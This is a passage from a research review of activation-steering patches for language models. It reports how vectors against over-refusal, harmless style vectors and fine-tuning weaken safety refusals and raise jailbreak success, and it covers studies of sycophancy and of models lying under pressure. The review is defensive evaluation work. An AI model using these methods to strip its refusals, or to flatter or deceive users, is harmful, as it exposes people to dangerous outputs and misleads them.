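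Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% in every case, so a developer who checked only reasoning would have missed much larger changes in social behaviors, such as sycophancy and attempts to prolong a conversation, and in moral and political judgments. Steering vectors meant to reduce hallucination moved political answers by up to 25 percentage points to the right in one model and up to 28 to the left in another.

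Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behavior affects others, using 67 behaviors in three models. They steered each behavior that responded to steering and had another model rate the answers for all 67 on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering one behavior changed the other in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The typical side effect was small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, but much larger than the shift of about 0.007 points from random vectors.

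Many of these effects followed one pattern, making answers more elaborate or more terse, but others were harder to predict. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. The angle between two vectors is the same whichever one the developer applies, so it cannot reliably predict their side effects.

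### Fixing needless refusals

Models trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes refuse innocent ones, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing innocent requests and checked three kinds of specificity, the extent to which a fix changes only its target. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity covers related behavior that should stay the same, in this case refusing harmful requests. Robust specificity is whether that related behavior holds when the inputs change, which they tested by adding jailbreak text to the harmful requests.

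They compared five ways of finding the vector:

- the difference of means
- the weights of a linear probe
- a vector trained to make helpful answers more probable
- ReFT-r1, which combines a probe with that kind of training
- partial orthogonalization, which separates needless refusals from justified ones

Partial orthogonalization starts with two differences of means. One, *f*, separates innocent requests that look harmful from plainly harmless ones, and the other, *t*, separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The method removes some or all of the overlap,

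*w* = *f* − λ*t*(*t*ᵀ*f*)

and then projects *w* out of the model's activations. For the other four methods, Goyal and Daumé added refusals of harmful requests to the examples of good behavior, so that the vector would not weaken them. They also chose the strength and position that best separated innocent requests from harmful ones on validation data.

The first row of the table gives the original scores for Llama-3.1-8B, and the other rows give changes from those scores. The middle columns give the share of innocent requests the model answered, on the dataset used to build the vectors and on a different one. The safety score is 1 minus a harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

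| Method | Innocent requests, same dataset | Innocent requests, new dataset | Safety, plain requests | Safety, with jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference of means | +0.08 | +0.15 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Linear probe | +0.10 | +0.32 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Trained vector | +0.04 | −0.21 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Partial orthogonalization | +0.09 | +0.57 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

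On Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the difference of means lowered safety on plain harmful requests only from 0.97 to 0.93, but with jailbreak text it lowered safety from 0.55 to 0.27. Safety with jailbreak text fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. On the other three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, it fell by 0.05 to 0.18. The trained vector on Qwen caused the smallest drop, but it also cut the model's MMLU score from 0.62 to 0.33. General ability otherwise held up well, so most of these patches would have passed the usual checks.

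Suppose, for example, that a model refuses any request that scores above 3 on an internal measure of danger. A plain harmful request scores 5. The same request with jailbreak text scores 3.5, as does an innocent request that the model wrongly refuses. A patch that subtracts 1 from every score lowers the innocent request to 2.5, so the model answers it. The plain harmful request drops to 4, so the model still refuses it, but the jailbreak version also drops to 2.5, and the model answers it.

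Goyal and Daumé's measurements are consistent with this explanation. In their plots of the models' activations, harmful requests with jailbreak text lay close to harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region affects both. Leaving harmful requests out of the examples gave nearly the same results, and the loss for the difference of means on Llama-3.1-8B was again 0.28. The examples of refusal contained only requests without jailbreak text, so they gave the vector little information about requests with it.

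### Reducing flattery without reducing agreement

The usual test of a patch against sycophancy counts how often the model agrees with opinions that users state. That number can fall because the model flatters less or because it disagrees with everyone. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, separates these explanations by presenting both sides of each topic in different conversations. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is agreeing with the user rather than expressing a preference. On factual topics, a good patch should not change how often the model agrees with the true statement.

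Buchan wrote opposing statements on 25 topics and presented them to Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a friend's remarks in casual conversation. On seven topics, including cats and dogs, the model usually agreed with both sides. But it agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and usually rejected the reverse, so testing only the first statement would have made a stable preference look like flattery.

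The steering vector was the average activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement. On the seven flattery topics, agreement started at 93.2% and fell by 88.9%. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, started at a similar 95.7% and fell by 14.3% in one analysis and 20% in another. A test of only false statements would have missed this loss, because the model already rejected nearly all of them before steering.

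The patch did more harm where there was less flattery to correct. When Buchan asked neutrally instead of casually, agreement on the flattery topics was only 5% even without steering. At half the original strength, the vector cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70% under the neutral framing, but by only 3% in casual conversation. A company that left this patch on for every conversation would therefore see the most harm on ordinary factual questions.

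The model's activations represented flattering and factual agreement differently, but the vector overlapped about equally with both. This may be partly because the examples contrasted agreement with disagreement instead of flattery with honest agreement. Using a better contrast or steering individual attention heads might be more selective. Buchan tested one vector type on one model. Mistral-7B could not provide a useful second test because the same kind of steering barely reduced flattery in that model.

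### Harmless vectors and harmful requests

A patch that has nothing to do with refusals can also make a model less safe. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used only harmless examples to build one vector to make models more willing to answer and another to make them write in JSON, a structured data format. They then tested three models on 400 harmful requests.

The first vector raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B answered from 2% to 38.5%. It also cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero, a benefit far too small to justify that increase. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from Llama-2-7B from 61% to 74%, and the share of harmful requests it answered from 0% to 11.5%. The models answered these harmful requests without any jailbreak. Automated jailbreaks also worked more often on the steered models. One method's success rate against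 Llama-2-7B rose from 77% to 95% with the first vector and to 88.75% with the JSON vector.

The JSON result matters for narrow faults because a patch against a verbal tic or a formatting habit is also unrelated to safety. Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal normally begins. Once a model has started with a bracket or a cheerful opening, it is no longer following the wording that usually leads to a refusal. The size of the measured damage depends partly on which automated judge is used. On a second set of harmful requests, the compliance vector cut Llama-3-8B's refusals from 25% to 11% according to one judge and from 86% to 30% according to another.

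Even steering in a random direction can weaken refusals. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on several families of models. In its later version, random steering raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model; the first version reported 2–27%. Steering with harmless features from sparse autoencoders had a comparable effect. Ong and colleagues found almost no effect from random vectors, but they averaged ratings over many kinds of prompt and limited the steering strength to keep the text coherent. A small average change can still include a few harmful requests that the model no longer refuses.

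Steering a model toward a trait can also change how easily it is jailbroken. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the vector, the success rate of jailbreaks rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. On plain harmful requests, the change was usually under 15 points. Larger models were not safer, and with one kind of jailbreak text, the average change grew from 3.3 points in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 17.9 in the 32-billion-parameter one.

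Steering toward sycophancy generally made jailbreaks more successful, so a patch that steers away from it might make them less so. But the vectors that made models more resistant to jailbreaks could also make them refuse innocent requests. A developer who patches a model against flattery should therefore measure both how often jailbreaks succeed and how often the model refuses innocent requests.

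Li, Fastowski and colleagues trace these effects to the refusal direction, the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Adding this direction makes a model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. In five of the six models, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in its effect on one kind of jailbreak. Ong and colleagues, however, found no positive correlation between this overlap and a vector's effect on refusal. They covered more behaviors and used mostly ordinary prompts, so the two results don't measure quite the same thing. Even so, low overlap doesn't prove that a patch is safe, so a developer has to test the patched model itself.

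### Fine-tuning can weaken safety too

Retraining has similar side effects. Xiong and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets could unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. Siu and colleagues cite other researchers' findings that supervised fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety can make a model less fair or worse at avoiding toxic language, and that RLHF can increase sycophancy and political bias.

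*Safety Offset Learning* (2026), the closest study to the problem of needless refusals, examines when training a model to answer harmless prompts that it used to refuse also makes it answer harmful ones. A developer fixing needless refusals by SFT would do roughly the same training, so the risk that Goyal and Daumé found with steering probably applies to training as well. The choice of harmless examples also matters. The paper cites He and colleagues (2024), who chose harmless training examples that resembled harmful data inside the model and found that fine-tuning on them reduced safety.

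*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that such losses occur because fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests toward refusals. If so, the model may still recognize a harmful request but no longer refuse it, which would also explain why developers can sometimes recover the lost safety.

Recovery may be incomplete, though. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from a model that handles images and text. After narrow fine-tuning, the model described an unrelated skydiving scene when asked about a picture, and a judge model scored the answer 95 for misalignment. After further training on harmless data, the model gave a judgmental, stereotyped answer that scored 55. This single example doesn't show how common the problem is.

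Training a model to prefer one refusal over another can make it refuse less. Xiong and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues (2025), who found that DPO can make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one while making both less probable. The lost probability shifts to other answers, which in bad cases have the opposite meaning.

These findings mean developers can't assume fine-tuning is the safe default, but they don't show which fix does less harm, because the steering studies didn't also fine-tune the same models to correct the same faults. A developer choosing between the two would need to run the same safety tests on both, including tests with jailbreak text.

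### Building safety into the vector

One response is to include refusals of harmful requests when building the vector. Xiong and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B with 50 harmless prompts paired with helpful answers and 50 harmful prompts paired with refusals. With the resulting vector, the model answered 5% of harmful requests, compared with 4% without steering and 36% with the original compliance vector in the same experiment. Under an automated jailbreak, it answered 76% with the new vector, 73% without steering and 93% with the original vector.

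This looks much better than Goyal and Daumé's attempt at the same thing, but the jailbreak already succeeded on most requests before steering, which left less room for steering to reduce safety. The patch also had little benefit, cutting refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to 1%. It is unclear whether the mixed examples would preserve safety with a vector that corrected a more serious problem.

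Another approach is to remove the refusal direction from finished steering vectors. When Li, Fastowski and colleagues did this, the vectors' effects on safety typically shrank by only 15–25%. One reason may be that refusal depends on more than one direction. Later layers can also turn what remains of a vector into a change along the refusal direction.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead train a direction *r* of length 1 to capture the part of a steering vector that weakens refusals of harmful prompts, then project it out of the vector. They optimize *r* to preserve those refusals as well as possible within two limits. The new vector must have nearly the same effect on the target behavior as the old one, and it must not make the model refuse more harmless prompts. Whenever the new vector exceeds a limit, the method gives that limit more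 weight in the next training step.

The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded across three steering vectors and seven test conditions. Three of the conditions used types of jailbreak that *r* was not trained on.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Trained direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
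| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

On average, the corrected vectors had 88% to 113% of the original vectors' effect on the target behavior, depending on the model. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits for one vector on Llama-3.1-8B, false refusals of harmless prompts rose by 50 percentage points. Even with the limits, the corrected vectors caused up to about 4 percentage points more false refusals on borderline prompts than the originals did.

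This is the best evidence that a developer can repair the damage a patch does to safety without retraining the model. But the main tests used vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, none of which is meant to change refusals. A patch against needless refusals is harder to repair this way, because it is meant to weaken refusals. Partial orthogonalization, which also removes a harmful component from such a vector, still lost 0.25 of the safety score on Llama-3.1-8B.

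### Steering only when it is needed

Conditional steering could limit the damage by leaving most prompts alone. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several versions built for safety, all of which add refusals instead of removing a habit. One uses activations to decide whether to steer toward refusal, and another adjusts the strength according to how harmful a prompt appears. A third, AlphaSteer, uses a null-space constraint to keep the patch from affecting harmless prompts, much as AlphaEdit uses one to protect old facts.

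Siu and colleagues tested a wider range of faults with a conditional method, which steers only when a prompt's activations are similar enough to a stored vector. It generally had smaller side effects on other behaviors than unrestricted steering and was at least as effective. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting they tried, with only minor side effects. But one vector against hallucination made Llama-3.1-8B more willing to answer harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral judgments.

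The method did worse on social bias because the prompts that needed correction looked too much like the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold, so the detector activated the patch too often. A detector for needless refusals would probably face a similar problem, since jailbreak text makes harmful requests resemble the innocent ones the patch is meant to help.

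## Whether the fix holds on new inputs

A patch that works on a developer's test questions may still fail in use. Its effect can vary even among questions of the same kind. The patch can also become weaker or do more damage when the system prompt, task, language or conversation length changes, and one that still works after one of these changes may fail after another.

### Questions of the same kind

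Early studies of steering mostly reported average effects, which can hide failures on individual questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each question separately. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 datasets, most of which covered a trait or opinion that a model might express, and tested them on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Each question offered two answers, only one of which showed the trait. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the researchers calculated

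propensity = logit of the answer with the trait − logit of the other answer

They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope, which they called steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended, near zero if it has no effect, and negative if it has the opposite effect.

Every vector backfired on some questions, and for several datasets the vector backfired on almost half. If the slope is 2 on 60% of questions and −1 on the other 40%, the average is 0.8. That looks like a modest success, but the patch makes the fault worse on 40% of questions.

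Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. The researchers had randomized whether the answer with the trait was labeled A or B, so that the vector would not favor one letter. Some vectors still worked much better when that answer was A, and others when it was B. "Yes" and "No" showed a similar difference. In many datasets, most of the variation had no known cause. The tests used one-letter answers, so they don't show how often a patch against flattery would backfire in ordinary conversation.

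### Measurements that predict unreliable steering

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for warning signs of unreliable steering in the activations used to build a vector. The thesis covers 36 two-choice datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat and identifies two useful measurements a developer can make before deploying a patch.

Directional agreement measures how closely the activation differences between paired training examples align with the steering vector. For each pair, the developer subtracts one activation from the other and takes the cosine of the angle between that difference and the steering vector. Suppose two pairs have differences of (3, 0) and (−1, 0). The steering vector is their average, (1, 0), which has a cosine of 1 with the first difference and −1 with the second. Adding this vector would probably strengthen the trait on questions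 like the first and weaken it on questions like the second. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the cosines were higher.

Separability measures how little the two groups of activations overlap along the steering vector. A standard version is

separability = (average with the trait − average without it) / typical spread within each group

Steering was more reliable for datasets with better separation, meaning a larger difference between the two groups' averages relative to the spread within each group. For example, if the averages are 4 and 0, the groups barely overlap when the spread is 1 but overlap heavily when it is 4, and the difference between the averages is then a poor guide to any single input.

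Steering with a fixed vector relies on the model representing the behavior as a single direction. Braun attributes unreliable steering to behaviors that don't fit this assumption, such as those a model represents along a curve. Rewriting the training prompts may not help much with such behaviors. Vectors from seven kinds of prompt pointed in different directions, but they performed about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

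The geometry of steering vectors is less useful for predicting whether a vector will transfer to different inputs. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tried to make models acknowledge a cue from the prompt in their written reasoning. On Gemma-3 12B, three of the four vectors built from different cues pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82. But a vector from one dataset worked on others without being aligned with their vectors. On Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned, yet steering had no effect. Low agreement or separability is a reason to reject a vector, but a vector with good values still needs to be tested on the new inputs.

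### Changed instructions

Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged each trait, in the system prompt or before the user's question. They built vectors under one set of instructions and applied them under another. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt usually worked well under the new one, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the average effect was weaker, and vectors for several traits failed under reasonable changes to the prompt.

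Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a disadvantage because developers most need a patch where a prompt brings out the fault more strongly than usual. A patch against flattery built under a neutral system prompt might do less in a product whose prompt asks the model to be warm and supportive. Jailbreak text is a more extreme change, and patches against needless refusals damaged safety most when the prompt contained such text.

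### New tasks and several patches at once

A patch for a habit of style has to work in every kind of text the model writes. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone, bullet points or rhyme, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They made the vectors from answers to short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, then used them to steer the models as they wrote summaries and emails.

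Some vectors were weak or made the text incoherent even on the original questions. The vectors for bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone and informal tone were among the ten most effective in both models. Those for rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences were among the ten least effective. A fixed vector changes every token in the same way, which suits a style that runs through the whole answer better than it suits rhyme, which matters mostly at the ends of lines.

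Many vectors had less effect on the new tasks, especially summaries. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became stronger. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because one judge model scored the original answers from 0 to 100 and another scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. The results show that a good score on the original questions poorly predicts performance on the new tasks, but they don't show exactly how much the behavior changed.

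A developer with several faults to fix may want to combine several vectors. Subbiah and colleagues tested this on the original questions, first with two vectors. In the table, "style" is the average score for the two intended styles, and the change is relative to using each vector alone. They counted a coherence score below 75 as a sign of incoherent text.

| How the vectors were combined | Qwen: style | Qwen: change | Qwen: coherence | Llama: style | Llama: change | Llama: coherence |
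|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed, then added | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Applied at different layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Averaged at their own strengths | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Scaled to length 1 and averaged, layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Scaled to length 1 and averaged, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

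Every combination weakened the styles by at least 15 points. Only scaling the vectors to the same length and then averaging them kept the text coherent in both models, but this method divides the strength among the vectors. The total strength for Qwen at layer 20 was 58, so if the vectors are at right angles to each other, each of two gets 29 and each of four gets 14.5. That probably explains why the text became more coherent and the styles weakened as the researchers added vectors. With four vectors on summaries and emails, most methods scored zero or below for style. A higher total strength might help, but the developer would have to search for it again with each new patch.

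### Other languages

Yang and colleagues built their fixes from English examples and tested them, at the same strength, in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared the gain in the overall score, which combines the concept's presence, relevance and fluency:

retention = average gain in the other four languages / gain in English

In the table, the number before each arrow is for English and the number after it is the average for the other languages. As before, the ratings run from 0 to 2.

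| Method | Concept gained, 2B | Relevance lost, 2B | Retention, 2B | Concept gained, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B | Retention, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 100% | 1.08 → 1.08 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 95% |
| LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 92% | 0.82 → 0.99 | 0.19 → 0.51 | 94% |
| SFT | 1.17 → 0.88 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 68% | 0.86 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.52 | 83% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 46% | 0.46 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.67 | 88% |
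| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 92% | 1.41 → 1.42 | 0.20 → 0.27 | 96% |

The intended effect often held in other languages, but the side effects grew. On the smaller model, the difference-of-means method added the concept just as strongly as in English but did more than twice as much damage to relevance and fluency, so its overall gain fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Of the 13 methods that clearly worked in English on that model, 11 damaged relevance more in the other languages and 9 damaged fluency more. A developer who checked only whether a habit had disappeared from Spanish answers would miss the added damage.

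The best steering method transferred at least as well as fine-tuning. A-PSR, which trains its vector, retained about as much of its gain as LoRA on both models, and on the larger one it reduced relevance in the new languages much less than LoRA did. SFT retained less, although its scores again come from far fewer concepts. Retention can also make a weak method look good. A linear probe had 123% retention on the larger model, but its gain in English was only 0.21.

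### An honesty vector that transferred

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a steering vector can work far from its training examples. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The model answered each question twice, under system prompts that differed only in a final instruction to tell the truth or to deflect. The researchers then trained a classifier on the two sets of answers to find the steering direction *d* and a boundary *m* between honest and dishonest activations.

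The researchers compared adding a fixed vector with two conditional methods, which change an activation only if its component along *d* is below *m*. If that component is *p*, the first method moves it to a fixed target *s*:

*h*′ = *h* + (*s* − *p*)*d*

The second reflects it across the boundary, with a strength α:

*h*′ = *h* + 2α(*m* − *p*)*d*

If *m* = 2, *s* = 5 and α = 1, an activation with *p* = 1 moves to 5 with the first method and to 3 with the second. An activation with *p* = 3 stays where it is.

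They then tested the same vector on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, and on *Among Us*, a game in which a few "impostors" must lie to the other players to win. In the game, they steered only the impostors.

| Fix | Honest answers on MASK (%) | Games won by crewmates (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 49 | 82.2 |
| Fixed vector | 77.1 | – | about 69 |
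| Move to target | 81.2 | 95 | 65.8 |
| Reflect | 75.5 | 80 | 78.9 |

In a replication on Qwen3.6-27B, the vector also improved honesty on MASK and helped the crewmates win. Llama's gains on MASK were largest when the model was lying about facts it knew or had just been given, and smaller for questions about statistics.

The results of the game are harder to interpret, because impostors who play badly also lose more often. Moving activations to the target lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the rise to 95% may reflect worse play. The reflection method lowered the score by only about 3 points, which makes the rise from 49% to 80% better evidence of honesty. On Llama, many activations from ordinary text fell near or below the honesty boundary, and moving them to the target damaged the model by shifting them a long way unnecessarily. Reflection moves activations near the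 boundary only slightly.

### Why this vector transferred

The fixed vector did almost as well as conditional steering on MASK, so conditional steering doesn't explain the transfer. Herbster and colleagues credit the training examples and the choice of layer. The matched prompts isolate honesty well, and the activations come from the model's own full answers, whereas Tan and colleagues used the tokens for multiple-choice options. But Herbster and colleagues did not test these factors separately.

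Building steering vectors from better examples may make only a small difference. *Genesis Steering* (2026) ranked examples by how likely they were to have been in the model's training data. Vectors built from the highest-ranked examples steered better than those from the lowest-ranked, but only by 0.007 to 0.033. On one model, all the vectors for needless refusals scored at least 0.983, with a maximum near 1, so there was little room for improvement.

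Which tokens the patch steers seems to matter more. Herbster and colleagues steered every token, including the prompt. Moving activations to the target raised the honesty score on their own test questions from 24 to 77 out of 100. When they steered only the answer, the score reached 42. Steering the prompt probably weakens the instruction to lie before the model starts to answer. Tan and colleagues steered only the last token, which may be one reason their vectors were less reliable.

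The results also fit Braun's measurements of separability. The researchers built a second vector, for compassion toward distressed users, and its two groups of activations were further apart than those for honesty. Steering with a fixed vector recovered 95% of the compassion lost under a hostile system prompt, compared with 74% of the honesty, although two traits are too few to establish a pattern.

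The new tests may also have been closer to the training examples than they appear. The training scenarios and MASK both pressure the model to hide something it knows, so the same internal change could help with both. The game differs more from the training scenarios, since its rules reward lying without directly telling the model to deny a past mistake. A verbal tic may not have a concept as broad as honesty behind it. The MASK scores are averages, so some answers could have become less honest even where the score improved.

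### Long conversations

Each answer in a conversation becomes part of the next prompt, so small flaws can build up. Herbster and colleagues tested the honesty vector in 20 five-turn conversations, in which a simulated user asked about one hidden part of a failure at a time. They tested the compassion vector in 40 ten-turn conversations. All three methods kept the intended trait throughout.

The writing held up less well. With a fixed vector for compassion, the text became less coherent over the ten turns. The share of four-word sequences repeated within a single answer rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn, while it stayed steady with the reflection method. This decline would not have shown up in a test of single answers. Ten turns is also short compared with the hundreds of steps a coding agent may take.

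### The same recipe on other models

A developer who changes models has to build a new vector, and the method that produced the old one may no longer work. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of the three is the usual patch made by adding a difference of means:

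- DoLa compares the last layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer and favors tokens whose probability has risen.
- Function vectors add together the average outputs of selected attention heads, recorded while the model reads worked examples of a task.
- Task vectors replace the activation at one layer with an activation recorded from a prompt that contains worked examples.

The original tests of DoLa used only first-generation Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models and tuned its settings for each. On one measure of truthfulness, DoLa improved two models, worsened three and made no difference to five. Llama 7B rose from 26% to 32%, while Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%.

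One study tested function vectors and task vectors on 11 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. The goal was to match the accuracy a model reaches after reading five examples. With default settings, function vectors reached at least 90% of that accuracy in 20% of the combinations of model and task, and after a search for better settings, they did so in 52%. Task vectors did so in 35%. The best layer varied widely, and the researchers found no feature of the models' design that explained the differences.

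These methods supply facts or skills, so the failure rates may not apply to patches meant to correct habits. For more typical vectors, Tan and colleagues found that traits that were easy to steer in one of their two models tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a correlation of 0.77. But the settings still differ between models. The best layer for honesty was 26 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B, so Herbster and colleagues recommend a new search for each model.

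### Weight edits and fine-tuning on new inputs

Researchers usually test an edited fact by rephrasing the question. The MEMIT edits that Meng and colleagues made to GPT-J mostly passed this test. Realistic questions can be harder, because MEMIT ties the edit to the last token of the subject's name. A user who asks about "the player who led the Bulls to six titles" doesn't name Michael Jordan, so the edit may have no effect. Da Silva and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues (2023) and Huang and colleagues (2024) in which edited facts were sometimes inconsistent across contexts.

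These results concern facts, so scores on rephrased questions can't be compared with scores for reducing flattery. For habits, an edit such as Steer2Edit starts from a steering vector and likely shares that vector's weaknesses on new inputs, because a direction that misrepresents the behavior still misrepresents it once it is in the weights.

Fine-tuning can learn a response that depends on the input, which may help it transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) includes a small test of this on an artificial task, in which a model predicted numbers from other numbers. A trained steering vector worked on new inputs of the same kind, explaining about 39% of the variation in the answers. When the researchers wrote the input numbers as English words, the vector failed, while a student model that had learned the task through training kept some of its ability. The comparison was uneven because the vector had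 only 2,048 adjustable numbers and acted on one token. The task also tested a skill rather than a habit.

Fine-tuning can also change behavior only under the conditions used in training, as happened with some of the goblin habits that Zhao and colleagues trained. A correction trained under one system prompt could likewise work only under that prompt, so developers should vary the prompts in the training data.

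Of these studies, only the language test by Yang and colleagues compares steering with LoRA and SFT on the same behaviors under the same shift, and it tested adding concepts rather than removing faults. Subbiah and colleagues did not fine-tune a model to follow the same writing preferences. Herbster and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation, by Rowan Wang and colleagues (2025), in which fine-tuning improved honesty more than steering did. Their own vector cut dishonest answers on MASK by about 60%, compared with 15% for steering in that evaluation. However, they did not test whether fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on the same 50 scenarios would do even better.

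## Whether a steering patch survives further fine-tuning

After release, the developer may train a patched model on new data, a customer may adapt it to another task, or an operator may compress it to run on cheaper hardware. These changes alter the weights around an embedded patch, while a separate patch then acts on activations that differ from those used to make it. The main evidence on embedded patches comes from Glass and colleagues, who found that the edit stays in the weights after fine-tuning but the behavior it suppressed can still return.

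### Fine-tuning five patched models

Glass and colleagues embedded two patches, one at a time, in five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. One patch suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and the other made answers shorter by amplifying a brevity direction. They removed the refusal direction completely in the three Llama models and reduced it by a different amount in each layer of Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. They then trained every patched model further, once with SFT and once with RLHF, updating all the weights each time.

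The SFT run used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a public dataset of instructions and answers. An estimated 0.1% of these answers, or roughly 260, are refusals, which directly oppose the refusal patch. The RLHF run used prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores. This also favors refusing, but more weakly, because the model receives only a score and has no example refusals to copy. Neither dataset contains much that directly opposes short answers.

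They measured the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts and the average length of answers to 300 prompts that asked for a brief reply. From these they calculated preservation, the share of a patch's effect that remains after further training. Llama-3.1-8B refused 96% of the harmful prompts originally, 1% with the patch and 51% after SFT, so its preservation is

(0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.47

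A score above 1 means the behavior moved further in the patch's direction during training, and a negative score means it moved back past where it began. The table gives preservation for each model.

| Model | Refusal patch, after SFT | Refusal patch, after RLHF | Brevity patch, after SFT | Brevity patch, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
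| Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

The refusal patch cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. The rate rose to 61% after SFT but only to 7% after RLHF. Answers with the brevity patch averaged 60.7 tokens before further training, 68.6 after SFT and 59.4 after RLHF.

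The RLHF results look much better, but they don't show that RLHF damages patches less than SFT does. The two methods used different data, and SFT ran for 1,024 steps, compared with about 420 for RLHF. SFT's learning rate, which controls the size of each step, was ten times higher. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and Glass and colleagues don't formally compare the two methods.

The models also varied widely after SFT. Llama-3-8B kept more than half of the refusal patch's effect, while SOLAR kept none. These scores are imprecise because they come from 100 prompts (the 95% interval for SOLAR runs from −0.20 to 0.10), but the differences between models are larger than this uncertainty. Qwen's low score for brevity is partly an artifact. Its answers were short to begin with, at 30.8 tokens, so an increase of about 10 tokens after SFT erased most of the effect.

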